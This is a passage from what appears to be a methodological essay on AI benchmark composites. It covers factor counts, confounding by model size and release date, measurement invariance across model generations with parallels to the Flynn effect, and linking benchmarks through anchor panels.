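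The share of variance that one dimension captures depends as much on how widely the models range in capability as on which tests are chosen. Suppose that each benchmark score is the sum of general capability and a skill specific to that benchmark, and that the specific skills have a standard deviation of 5 points. In a sample of models ranging from very weak to very strong, general capability might have a standard deviation of 10. Any two benchmarks then correlate at 0.80, and with ten benchmarks the first principal component captures 82% of the variance. Among the leading models alone, general capability might have a standard deviation of only 3. The correlation then falls to 0.26 and the first component's share to 34%, although the specific skills vary as much as before.

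Epoch AI warns about this in its own correlations because the METR time horizons in its data cover models released from 2019 to 2025. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) looked only at the leading models on three leaderboards and estimated between 2.9 and 4.8 effective dimensions. *BenchScope* (2026) treats the number of dimensions as dependent on both the benchmark and the population of models.

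Most tables of benchmark scores have gaps. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that two dimensions are enough to approximate a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but it also points out that testers tend to run popular models on popular benchmarks, so the available scores are not a random sample of all possible scores.

Standard principal component analysis needs a complete table, and the method of filling the gaps can affect the result. When *a fast and loose clustering of llm benchmarks* gave every missing score the benchmark's average, the benchmarks grouped by release date and by which models testers had run on them, instead of by content. Epoch filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. This is more sensible, but it makes the filled cells follow patterns already in the table, which can make the main dimensions look stronger than they are.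 A fair parallel analysis should use random tables with the same gaps, filled in the same way.

### Two models with the same index value

A second dimension means that models with the same index value can be good at different things. In a hypothetical example, models A and B both have an index value of 150, and two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Model A is 8 points better at agentic tasks than its index value implies and 8 points worse at mathematics. Model B is the reverse.

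| | Agentic benchmark | Mathematics benchmark | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 69% | 31% | 50% |
| Model B | 31% | 69% | 50% |
| Prediction from the index | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The index matches the average score but is off by 19 percentage points on each individual score. At the pace that Ho and colleagues measured in 2025, 8 points is about seven months of progress. A forecaster who used the index to predict when a model like A would reach a given level in mathematics would be about seven months too early.

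The index values also depend on the mix of benchmarks. If the index included three mathematics benchmarks for every agentic one, all equally weighted, Model A's value would fall to about 146 and Model B's would rise to about 154.

Real models with similar overall scores can be just as different. In Burnell and colleagues' results, BLOOM and a Cohere model from November 2022 have almost the same average across the three factors (0.31 and 0.32, in units close to standard deviations). The Cohere model scores 0.98 on comprehension and −0.02 on language modelling, while BLOOM scores −0.11 and 1.06. Maimon and colleagues show two models that have clearly different profiles across the eight factors but nearly equal ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

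However, using more dimensions does not always produce a better single score. For the 13 models that Maimon and colleagues could compare with Chatbot Arena, the average of the eight factors had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, while a plain average of the task scores had a rank correlation of about 0.86.

Hardy and colleagues point out that even a full list of benchmark scores can hide such differences. Two models may get the same score on an instruction-following test, one because it is generally capable and the other because its developers tuned it for that kind of test. Only the first model's score suggests that it will do well on other tasks. When they ranked models by the general factor alone, after adjusting for who submitted them and how they were tuned, about 90% of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in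 the top 1%.

### What a count says about future models

The strong first dimension gives some support to forecasts. Researchers have found it in different samples, with different tests and methods, so it is reasonable to expect that the next model trained in a similar way will also be generally better or worse across benchmarks. The smaller dimensions roughly indicate how far its score on a particular benchmark might differ from the prediction.

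But a count of dimensions only describes differences between the models in the sample. An ability that every model lacks cannot appear as a dimension, because the models do not differ in it. Two abilities that developers have always improved together will look like one, even if either could be improved alone.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the single large dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for progress on each. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds, so counting dimensions cannot tell them apart. Forecasts are much safer in the deep world, because in the contingent one the index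 predicts a skill only while developers keep investing in it.

Claudiness is some evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI does not consider this strong evidence. The component is also borderline and comes from a table in which many missing scores had been filled in, so it cannot support a firm conclusion.

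Testing factors on models outside the sample is more informative than counting the factors. Maimon and colleagues fitted eight factors to 48 older models, then used those factors to reconstruct the scores of up to 12 newer ones. The average squared error was 0.10 for the older models and between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. Some increase is normal because the factors were fitted to the older models. Maimon and colleagues conclude that newer models have moved within the existing structure without adding dimensions. However, the error would also be larger if the newer models differed in ways that the eight factors do not cover, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

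The newer models in that test were not necessarily stronger. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* tests 11 methods for predicting a model's full benchmark score from a small part of the benchmark. All of the methods rely on similarity between models, and they are markedly less accurate when the model is stronger than the ones used to fit them.

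## Is the common factor a capability or a proxy for size and date?

Researchers usually fit factors to the benchmark scores of models that vary widely in size and generation, which strengthens the first factor. This variation can produce a strong factor even when scores on different tests are uncorrelated among similar models.

Suppose two groups of models take two tests. The older models average 30% on both tests, and the newer ones average 80%. Within each group, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two tests are uncorrelated. If we pool equal numbers from each group, each group's average is 25 points from the overall mean of 55%. This contributes 25² = 625 to the variance of each test and to the covariance between them. Differences within the groups add 5² = 25 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation across all the models is therefore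 625 / 650, or about 0.96.

The figure of 0.96 is correct for the pooled sample, since a model that scores around 80% on one test will probably score around 80% on the other. But it doesn't help choose between two newer models. A forecaster can infer from it only that whatever changed between the generations raised both scores, which could happen in either the "deep" or the "contingent" world.

Psychologists have a similar problem with age. In *Reliability and validity of the UK Biobank cognitive tests*, most correlations between a short clinical screening test and the other tests shrank after the researchers controlled for age, but most remained statistically significant. The correlation with a pattern-completion test fell from 0.22 to 0.14. For language models, the obvious variables to control for are size and release date.

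### Removing size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) studied 4,395 open models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It used their scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly reasoning problems that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

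Kearns fitted an S-curve to each subtask to predict a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. Size explained 52% of the variance on the subtask it predicted best and 12% on the one it predicted worst. He then subtracted the predictions from the actual scores and correlated the remainders. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34.

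Kearns also ran factor analyses with five factors each. In the plain version, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 subtasks. Log model size explained nearly half of the variation between models on this factor (R² = 0.474). He then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size influences the factors and the factors influence the scores through an S-curve. This version had three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the plain version was illusory and merely a proxy for scale, and he argues the same of the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found.

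However, the structured model differs from the plain one in two ways. It includes size, and it also transforms the scores so that a linear method can handle the S-curve. Kearns fitted a version with only the transformation, which shows which change broke up the dominant factor:

| Scores | Size included? | Share of the two largest factors | Error in reproducing the correlations (RMSEA) |
|---|---|---|---|
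| Raw | No | 72% and 16% | 0.088 |
| Transformed | No | 41% and 37% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% and 36% | 0.068 |

The transformation split the dominant factor before size was added to the model, and adding size changed the shares by about a point at most.

The transformation may also have created some of the split. It stretches differences near the guessing level, where scores carry the least information. On a subtask with two answer options, a rise from 51% to 53% counts for as much as a rise from 75% to 88%. Most of the subtasks have 250 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points. The transformation magnifies this noise on hard subtasks, where many models are close to guessing, which could make those subtasks look less related to easy ones than they are.

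The content of the three factors fits this explanation fairly well. The largest factor covers tasks such as counting objects and begins to rise in small models. The second, which covers sarcasm and logical deduction, rises later, and the third, which covers multi-step tracking, appears mostly in the largest models. Kearns interprets these as three capabilities, but a single capability measured by subtasks of increasing difficulty would also produce curves that start to rise at different model sizes.

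Kearns's statistical case for including size rests on two criteria, AIC and BIC, which measure how probable a statistical model makes the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter. Both improved by about 3,300 points when he added size to the transformed version, which required only five more parameters. This is strong evidence that size helps predict scores. But a real general capability that grows with size would produce the same result, so the improvement doesn't show that the general factor is illusory.

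Absolute fit, meaning how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations, became slightly worse. A likely reason is that the structured model lets size affect scores only through the five factors, so it cannot represent any direct effect of size on individual subtasks.

### The correlation that remains

A correlation of 0.48 remained after Kearns removed the effect of size. This is a better test of the claim, because the correlation should have dropped to around zero if the general factor were only a proxy for parameter count.

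Suppose instead that there is one real factor and that size explains 47.4% of it. An average correlation of 0.64 means that the factor accounts for 0.64 of a typical subtask's variance, with the other 0.36 specific to the subtask. Removing size leaves 52.6% of the factor's variance:

0.526 × 0.64 = 0.337

The specific part stays the same, so the expected correlation is

0.337 / (0.337 + 0.36) = 0.48

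This matches what Kearns observed, though partly by luck, because the calculation treats all subtasks as equally dependent on the factor and ignores the smaller factors. Still, the remaining correlation is about what we would expect if there were a real general factor and size were one of its main causes. Kearns's prediction experiment also supports this, since size alone predicted held-out subtasks less well than the factors did.

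Kearns could reply that parameter count is a crude measure of scale. Developers may train two models with 8 billion parameters on very different amounts of text, and the one trained on more will tend to do better on everything, so some of the remaining correlation could still come from scale. This is probably true, but if "scale" includes the amount of data, its quality and the skill of the training team, a proxy for scale is hard to distinguish from a measure of capability.

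Another common cause is shared ancestry. Many models on open leaderboards are modified versions of the same base model, and they inherit its strengths and weaknesses on every test. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) controlled for the base model in data on more than 1,500 models and six benchmarks, and found three capabilities linked in a chain, from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematical reasoning. The direction of the chain depends on the assumptions of the causal model. But the capabilities were still connected after controlling for the base model, which is more evidence that the common factor isn't just a by-product of shared ancestry.

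### Removing release date

Developers of the strongest models mostly don't publish parameter counts, so *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release date instead. The data come from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026 and cover 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. The main results are based on the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

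Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data. One hypothesis concerned four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or the use of software tools.

| Hypothesis | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of shared variance | 74.5%, passed |
| The dominant factor tracks release date | R² of at least 0.30, the highest of any factor | 0.505, passed |
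| Removing date shrinks its share | A drop of at least 15 percentage points | 14.9 points, failed |
| Economic benchmarks form their own factor once date is removed | A separate factor that passes parallel analysis | Only one factor passes, failed |

To remove the effect of release date, Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept the differences from the line. This removes part of the covariance between every pair of benchmarks. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks in this data is 0.79. Suppose two benchmarks have an ordinary correlation of 0.79 and each has a correlation of 0.7 with release date. If their scores are scaled to have a variance of 1, their covariance is also 0.79. The trend accounts for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of that covariance, leaving 0.30, and for 0.49 of each benchmark's variance, leaving 0.51. The correlation after adjustment is 0.30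 / 0.51, or 0.59.

For all the benchmarks together, Zhu writes the adjustment as

Σ_r = Σ − σ_d² b bᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the scores, Σ_r is that matrix after adjustment, σ_d² is the variance of release date, and b lists the benchmarks' slopes over time. The matrix b bᵀ contains the product of the slopes for every pair of benchmarks. Every row is a multiple of b, so the matrix has rank one, and one number per benchmark determines all of it.

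A linear time trend and a single common factor add matrices of the same form to the covariances between benchmarks, built from slopes for the trend and loadings for the factor. If the general factor were only a shared linear trend, the two matrices would be identical, and subtracting the trend's matrix would remove the factor. In Zhu's data, parallel analysis still keeps one factor after this subtraction, so the benchmarks share something beyond a linear trend.

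Some of the common factor that remains after Zhu's adjustment could still be due to date. The adjustment removes only a linear trend, so if progress sped up during the period, all the benchmarks would still share the curved part of the trend.

The 14.9-point drop is a much weaker result than its closeness to the 15-point pass mark suggests, because its 95% interval runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop. Zhu also acknowledges having based the pass mark on a misreading of Kearns's results, which Zhu took to show that correcting for size lowered the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%.

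The share is an unstable measure. A one-factor solution would give that factor 100% of the shared variance by definition, so Zhu had to calculate the share from a three-factor solution, which has two more factors than parallel analysis supports. The drop is 24.1 points when each model appears only once, at its best setting. Among the 58 configurations with known training computation, the drop is 16.5 points when Zhu removes date and 9.3 when Zhu removes both date and computation. Removing both takes at least as much variance from every benchmark as removing date alone, so the smaller drop does not mean that date and computation together account for less of the factor.

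Transforming the scores also has inconsistent effects. Kearns's transformation lowered the dominant factor's share to 41% in Kearns's data, but a similar one raised it to 91.8% in Zhu's data. For these reasons, the factor's R² with date and its survival after the adjustment are better evidence than the size of the drop.

In the three-factor solution, after the date adjustment, all four economic benchmarks have their highest loadings on the same factor, from 0.50 to 1.01. But that factor correlates at 0.67 with the factor for physics and hard reasoning, which correlates at 0.72 with the one for academic knowledge. Zhu therefore treats the grouping as a refinement of one main dimension and as a hypothesis to test on new data.

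### Progress or test preparation?

Zhu points out that the part of the scores aligned with release date contains real progress, because newer models have better data, algorithms and training methods. Removing the effect of date therefore doesn't leave a purer measure of capability. If every new model were better at everything, the adjustment would remove that improvement. So an R² of 0.505 with release date doesn't mean that half of the factor is spurious.

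But some of the improvement over time may come from training on tasks like those in the benchmarks, rather than from broader capability. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models (models before any tuning for chat or instructions) trained before and after November 2023. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After all the models received the same extra training on similar tasks, the newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant.

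They also recreated the gap by giving this extra training only to older models, which gained about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. In another experiment, they took two benchmarks on which newer models had no clear advantage and rewrote them as multiple-choice tests in the style of MMLU. The newer models then scored much higher than the older ones. Newer models are apparently better at answering multiple-choice questions, which would raise their scores on many benchmarks at once.

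This is a problem for a composite because skill at taking tests can look like a general capability if most of the tests share a format. The result applies to fairly small models that predate the spread of reasoning models, so it doesn't show how much of the progress since then came from test preparation. Better preparation can also be a real improvement for users who need the task done and won't train the model further.

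Test preparation does not seem to create the common factor, however. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. If unequal preparation created the common factor, this training should have made the model rankings less similar across benchmarks. Instead, the rankings became more similar for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the largest principal component captured 86% of the variance, or 93% within a single family of models. The smaller components in ordinary scores may therefore partly reflect which tasks each developer prepared for.

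The models in that study ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a range that wide would produce a large component in any case. The experiment supports a single dimension of potential but doesn't separate it from size.

### Forecasting with a shared cause

The surviving factor in Zhu's data helps when comparing models released at about the same time. Models that are better than their contemporaries on one benchmark tend to be better on others, unlike the models within each group in the invented example. But a forecaster who extends the index over time relies on the part of the factor that changes with date, and the surviving factor has no linear trend to extend. It is some evidence that the benchmarks draw on common abilities, but it can't show that benchmark scores will keep improving together.

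Whether composite scores predict future capabilities depends on the causes of progress. A cause can affect some tasks more than others. *Towards Fundamental Language Models (2025)* reports that the logarithm of model size explains 81% of the variance in factual knowledge but about 50% in linguistic competence, and that knowledge rises about twice as fast as linguistic competence with size. A single factor can describe this pattern if each task has its own slope, and forecasts will work as long as the ratio between the slopes stays the same.

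The ratio can change when progress has more than one cause. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of time from that of pre-training computation, which is the computation used in a model's initial training on large amounts of text. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a curve showing the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given amount of computation, then checked whether it still held for models from the next period.

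On four benchmarks, mainly of knowledge and reasoning, the share of newer models above the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the expected 2%. The share rose above that range on difficult mathematics problems and, to a lesser extent, on instruction-following. More computation thus raised the attainable scores on all six benchmarks, while other improvements over time helped mainly on the latter two.

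A possible reason is that mathematics and instruction-following depended more on post-training, the further training that developers do after the initial pre-training. In the same study, models that had only been through pre-training scored close to the best attainable level on a knowledge benchmark, but far below it on mathematics and instruction-following.

This could affect a forecast. Suppose, for example, that growth in pre-training raises scores in both knowledge and mathematics by 4 points a year, and that better post-training adds another 4 points a year in mathematics only. Knowledge scores then rise by 4 points a year, mathematics scores by 8, and an index that averages them by 6. As long as both gains continue at these rates, one factor describes progress perfectly.

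Now suppose that pre-training stops growing while post-training keeps improving at the same pace. The index rises by only 2 points a year, so it takes three years to gain 6 points:

| | Knowledge | Mathematics | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain expected from the old pattern | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Actual gain over three years | 0 | 12 | 6 |

Even a forecaster who knew the future value of the index exactly would be wrong by 4 points on each subject.

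## What must stay constant for the index to keep its meaning?

In that example, a model from before the change and one from after it could have the same index value but different scores in both subjects. The index would then lack measurement invariance, the condition that test-takers with equal ability have the same expected scores whatever their group. For a forecast, the two groups are the models used to fit the curves and later models.

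### The definition and its grades

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a standard definition, which the psychologist William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X stands for the test scores, ξ for the underlying ability, g for the group and F for the distribution of the scores. The equation means that test-takers with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Groups can still differ in average ability, and therefore in average score.

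Researchers often test this with the linear factor model, adding an intercept α_i for each test i:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

The loading is λ_i, the remainder is ε_i, and the intercept is the expected score when ξ is zero. Researchers fit the model to both groups at once and, step by step, require more of these values to be equal across the groups. If the fit gets clearly worse at some step, invariance fails at the grade that step tests. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) defines the first three grades below, and *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the fourth.

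| Grade | What must be equal in both groups | In the index's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests depend on which factors | Every benchmark still depends on the one capability |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Each benchmark keeps its slope |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Each benchmark keeps its difficulty |
| Strict | The variance of the remainders as well | Each benchmark keeps its noise level |

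The third column follows from the index's formula. Multiplying out α_b(C_m − D_b) gives α_b C_m − α_b D_b, so the slope α_b acts as the loading, and the difficulty D_b sets the intercept, −α_b D_b.

Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, warn that equal loadings are not enough, contrary to a widespread belief. If the loadings stay the same but the difficulties change, the index still correctly measures the distances among old models and among new ones. But it gives the wrong distance between old and new models, which is what a trend over time consists of. Finding a strong first factor in every generation of models is therefore no evidence of scalar invariance.

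### A benchmark that becomes easier for new models only

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. Developers then train their new models on similar tasks, and for those models the benchmark behaves as if its difficulty were 140. A new model with a capability of 150 scores σ(0.1 × 10), or 73%, while an old model with the same capability scores 50%. On the old curve, 73% corresponds to a capability of 160. The new model's scores on benchmarks that the training didn't affect still correspond to 150.

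Refitting the curve doesn't solve this. If the fit gives the benchmark a compromise difficulty of 145 for all models, the old model's 50% corresponds to a capability of 145 and the new model's 73% to 155, even though the two models are equally capable.

The index moves further when more benchmarks have shifted. With ten equally informative benchmarks, one shift of this size raises the new model's value to about 151. If five have shifted, the value is about 155. The formula then predicts 62% on every benchmark, but the model scores 73% on the five that shifted and 50% on the other five.

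If all ten benchmarks have shifted, the value is 160 and every score fits perfectly. Scores depend only on the gap between capability and difficulty, so no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish this shift from a real gain of ten points. Statistical tests of invariance can detect only benchmarks that have shifted relative to the rest.

A change in slope causes a different error. Suppose the difficulty stays at 150 but the slope for new models falls from 0.1 to 0.05. A new model at 150 still scores 50%, but one at 170 scores 73% instead of 88%, and the old curve converts that 73% to 160. Progress above the benchmark's difficulty would therefore appear half as fast as it is.

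Sühr and colleagues doubt that invariance holds even between today's language models, because developers tune them to different degrees on different data. They point out that MMLU contains 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra legal training that raised a model's accuracy in law by 20 percentage points would raise its overall MMLU score by 2.5 points, but it would be odd to call that a gain in general intelligence.

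A forecaster doesn't need Meredith's condition to hold strictly, though. Full scalar invariance also failed in *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers*, which cites a common rule that researchers can still compare group averages if at least two intercepts per factor are equal. They do need to know which intercepts are equal. Averaging also reduces the error in a composite. If the shifts in difficulty were independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points and no overall direction, an index of 40 equally weighted benchmarks would be off by about 1.6 points. For a new model with only four useful scores, the minimum for Epoch's index, the error would be about 5 points.

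Shifts in benchmark difficulty do not average out when they go in the same direction. Developers prepare their models for many popular benchmarks at once, which should make most of those benchmarks easier.

### The precedent of rising IQ scores

Psychologists have debated the same problem for decades. Average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. If the tests were invariant across generations, the gains would reflect growth in the abilities the tests are meant to measure.

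In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked this in five datasets. Three contained new Dutch results: an adult intelligence test from 1967 and 1999, an aptitude test from 1984 and 1995, and a children's test from 1982 and 1993. The other two came from earlier studies. Invariance between generations did not hold. Some but not all subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that people of equal measured ability but different generations got different scores, by the same amount at every level of ability. This bias in human tests corresponds to the shifted difficulty in the example.

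Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, used a theory of how people solve reasoning problems to predict violations of invariance between generations on two tests. In both tests, people continue a series of letters or words. Such a theory offers a reason for the violations, which a statistical test does not.

More recently, Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, analysed 1,187 American children tested between 1957 and 1999 on three versions of the same intelligence test. Their model lets birth date affect a subtest in two ways, through general ability and directly. In simplified form:

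subtest score = loading × general ability + direct effect × birth date + effect of test version + remainder

The practical subtests (such as arranging blocks) rose more than their loadings implied, and the verbal ones rose less, so the gains did not all come through general ability. If they had, every direct effect would be zero, and each subtest would have risen in proportion to its loading.

Psychologists disagree about what such uneven gains mean. Some call them "hollow", arguing that people improved at particular subtests and not in intelligence itself. Others reply that better living conditions let people specialise, so even real improvement would be uneven. Invariance does sometimes hold. In *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024) report that it held while scores on reasoning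 with figures fell, so that fall can be read as a fall in the ability.

The precedent shows that a test can rank people well within each generation and still misstate the difference between generations. Two differences between people and AI systems suggest that this problem will be worse for AI. First, the ADeLe Team, a research group that has proposed a different way of measuring AI capabilities, argues that the structure of human abilities is very stable over time, while developers keep creating new kinds of AI system. Second, developers choose training data with benchmarks in mind, whereas parents don't raise children to score well on a particular intelligence test.

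Being able to experiment gives AI researchers a large advantage over psychologists, who can't bring back the young adults of 1967 and give them a modern upbringing. AI researchers can rerun an old open-weight model, rewrite the questions, or give old and new models identical training before the test, as Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt did.

### Tests across generations of models

No published study appears to have formally tested whether a composite such as Epoch's index measures the same thing across generations of models. Researchers have tested single benchmarks, usually by looking for differential item functioning, in which some questions are easier for old models than for new models of equal overall ability, or the reverse.

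The closest to a test across generations comes from Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*. They used 66 models and 1,055 programming-contest problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. First they estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone. Then they held that ability fixed and asked whether models released after September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived, did better on the hard problems than it predicted:

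log-odds of success = ability − difficulty + δ (for newer models on hard problems only)

If invariance held, δ would be zero. The main estimate is 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.67. A δ of 0.40 would raise a success rate of 18% to 25%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, it would have the same effect as lowering the difficulty by four points.

This is a violation of invariance, but it is modest and the evidence for it is somewhat fragile. The estimate assumes that hard problems separate models as sharply as the others do, and the violation would disappear if hard problems separated them about a fifth more sharply. Leaving out OpenAI's models lowers the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small correction for bias. When Meng and colleagues allowed for possible differences between whole families of models, the interval included zero. The problems also all come from competitive programming.

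The same study supports composites, because a single rising ability can explain much of the apparent shift in METR's data toward progress on harder tasks. On tasks that take people 15 to 60 minutes, success rates rose by 6 percentage points a year before September 2024 and by 37 afterwards. A Rasch model with fixed difficulties and one rising ability predicts 39 points a year for the later period, because AI models had reached the steep part of the curve for those tasks. Progress was clearly faster than predicted only on tasks of more than four hours, at 21 points a year against 13.

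Even that difference is hard to interpret, because newer models usually run with newer software for using tools. In Meng and colleagues' data, only one newer model was tested on the longest tasks with software used in both periods. For the index to keep its meaning, testing conditions must also stay comparable, or testers must measure the effect of changing them.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of every MMLU question twice, once from 99 older models such as Llama 2 and once from 606 newer ones such as Llama 3. The two sets of estimates correlate at 0.83. If estimation noise were the only difference between them, the correlation would be 0.97, so some questions became easier or harder relative to others. Epoch's index uses only the overall MMLU score, where these changes may cancel out. However, the correlation would not reveal a shift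 in difficulty shared by all the questions, and such a shift would distort a trend more.

Paquin and Jain also compared model families directly and found that between 30% and 45% of the questions were noticeably easier or harder for models from three other families than for Llama models of similar ability.

In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tried to detect the effects of leaked test questions by comparing models released before a benchmark with models released after it, and found that this doesn't work. In one dataset, 9 of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to be certainly free of leaked questions. In a larger one, the clean models were so much weaker than the rest that the estimated effect on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on the averaging method.

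Xiao and Cheng compared models' results on original benchmark questions and on paraphrases of them. A model that has memorised a question rather than learned the skill should do worse when the wording changes. Across 47 public models and four benchmarks, rankings on the original and paraphrased questions correlated at 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. They conclude that contamination is mostly uniform across models, so it inflates scores without changing the rankings.

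This is reassuring for anyone who wants to pick the best model today. It is less reassuring for forecasters, because if inflation is uniform among contemporary models but grows from one generation to the next, it adds to the trend. The method also isn't meant to detect practice on similar tasks, and it found no sign of contamination in two models that the researchers had trained on a benchmark's official practice questions. The targeted training in the example above could also go undetected.

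A whole composite would be harder to test formally. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* explains that the factor model must first fit acceptably within each group, because otherwise there is no point in forcing the groups to share its values. That study had to abandon its comparison for this reason. Ilić and Gignac's one-factor model of benchmark scores fell well short of their standard for fit, so a test of invariance might fail at this first step.

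### Linking old benchmarks to new ones

In practice, benchmarks saturate and testers replace them, although this section has so far assumed that the benchmarks stay the same while the models change. Linking uses shared test-takers or questions to put an old and a new test on one scale.

Epoch's formula shows what a link through shared models has to establish. Write logit(p) for ln(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the S-curve. For a model that has taken both benchmarks,

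logit(new score) = (α_new / α_old) × logit(old score) + α_new (D_old − D_new)

This is a straight line whose slope gives the ratio of the two benchmarks' slopes and whose height gives their difference in difficulty. A slope of 1 means the new benchmark is harder or easier by a constant amount. Other slopes are no problem as long as researchers know them accurately, which requires enough models tested on both benchmarks.

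Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited two such links, using public records up to August 2026:

| Link | Shared systems | Slope (95% interval) | Systems needed to detect a 10% departure from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons, version 1.0 to 1.1 (log scale) | 7 | 1.206 (1.021 to 1.390) | 31 |
| MMLU to MMLU-Pro (logit scale) | 6 | 0.976 (0.793 to 1.159) | 23 |

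If the METR slope is accurate, a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Five doublings, a 32-fold increase on the old version, would be a 65-fold increase on the new one. A forecaster who joined old results to new ones without converting them could mistake the change of test for faster progress. Costa's fitting method treats the old measurements as exact, which tends to make a slope too shallow, so the true slope may be steeper.

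The link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro looks like a simple shift only on some scales. The slope is 1.04 on a probit scale, which uses a slightly different S-curve, but 1.31 for raw percentages and 1.98 for their logarithms. MMLU-Pro also has different questions, offers more answer options and requires more reasoning, so Costa treats the comparison as a stress test and doesn't claim that the two benchmarks measure the same thing.

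With so few systems, a link's departure from 1 must be about 25% to have an 80% chance of being detected. The estimates of 23 and 31 systems assume that future systems would be as noisy and as widely spread as the present ones. If they were spread over twice the range, about a quarter as many would give the same precision.

A 10% error in a benchmark's fitted slope has little effect on the estimated capability of a model near the benchmark's difficulty, but the effect grows with distance. If the slope is 10% too steep, a model that is really 30 points above the difficulty appears to be about 27 points above it. This matters for forecasts because they concern the models furthest from the difficulty.

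Epoch's index has an advantage over Costa's two links because it ties every benchmark to many others at once. Ho and colleagues used a table with about 35 scores per benchmark. But the hardest benchmarks have few scores well above zero, and the earliest models connect to the latest only through a chain of intermediate ones. If a chain has four links, each with an independent error of 2 points, the total error is typically about 4 points.

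Costa's audit found gaps in other data that forecasters use. Of 62 selected systems, only seven had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon, so there is little public evidence for forecasting one from the other. METR also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record. These results are useful, but they share tasks and procedures, so an error in the method could affect all of them.

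### Planning the anchors in advance

Costa recommends designed anchor panels, which are systems or questions that testers choose in advance to connect successive versions of a test. The panels should cover the whole range of scores and several families of models.

Anchor models are a fixed set of systems that testers run on every new benchmark to measure how hard it is compared with the old ones. Anchors eventually stop being useful as benchmarks get harder, because their scores fall toward zero. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model 20 points below the benchmark's difficulty scores 12%, and one 40 points below scores 2%. Testers therefore need to add stronger anchors while the older ones still give useful scores.

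They also need continued access to the models. Meng and colleagues note that developers no longer offer the leading models from before September 2024, so nobody can run them on a new benchmark to repeat the comparison. Open-weight models don't have this problem, but a panel of only open-weight models would leave out most of the strongest systems.

Testers can't use anchor models to tell whether a benchmark works differently for new models. For that they need anchor questions, which they keep secret and repeat unchanged in every version. These also become less useful over time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that many benchmark questions no longer challenged the 72 models in its data that were released after June 2024. It argues for publishing the results for each question so that researchers can find the ones that now work differently.

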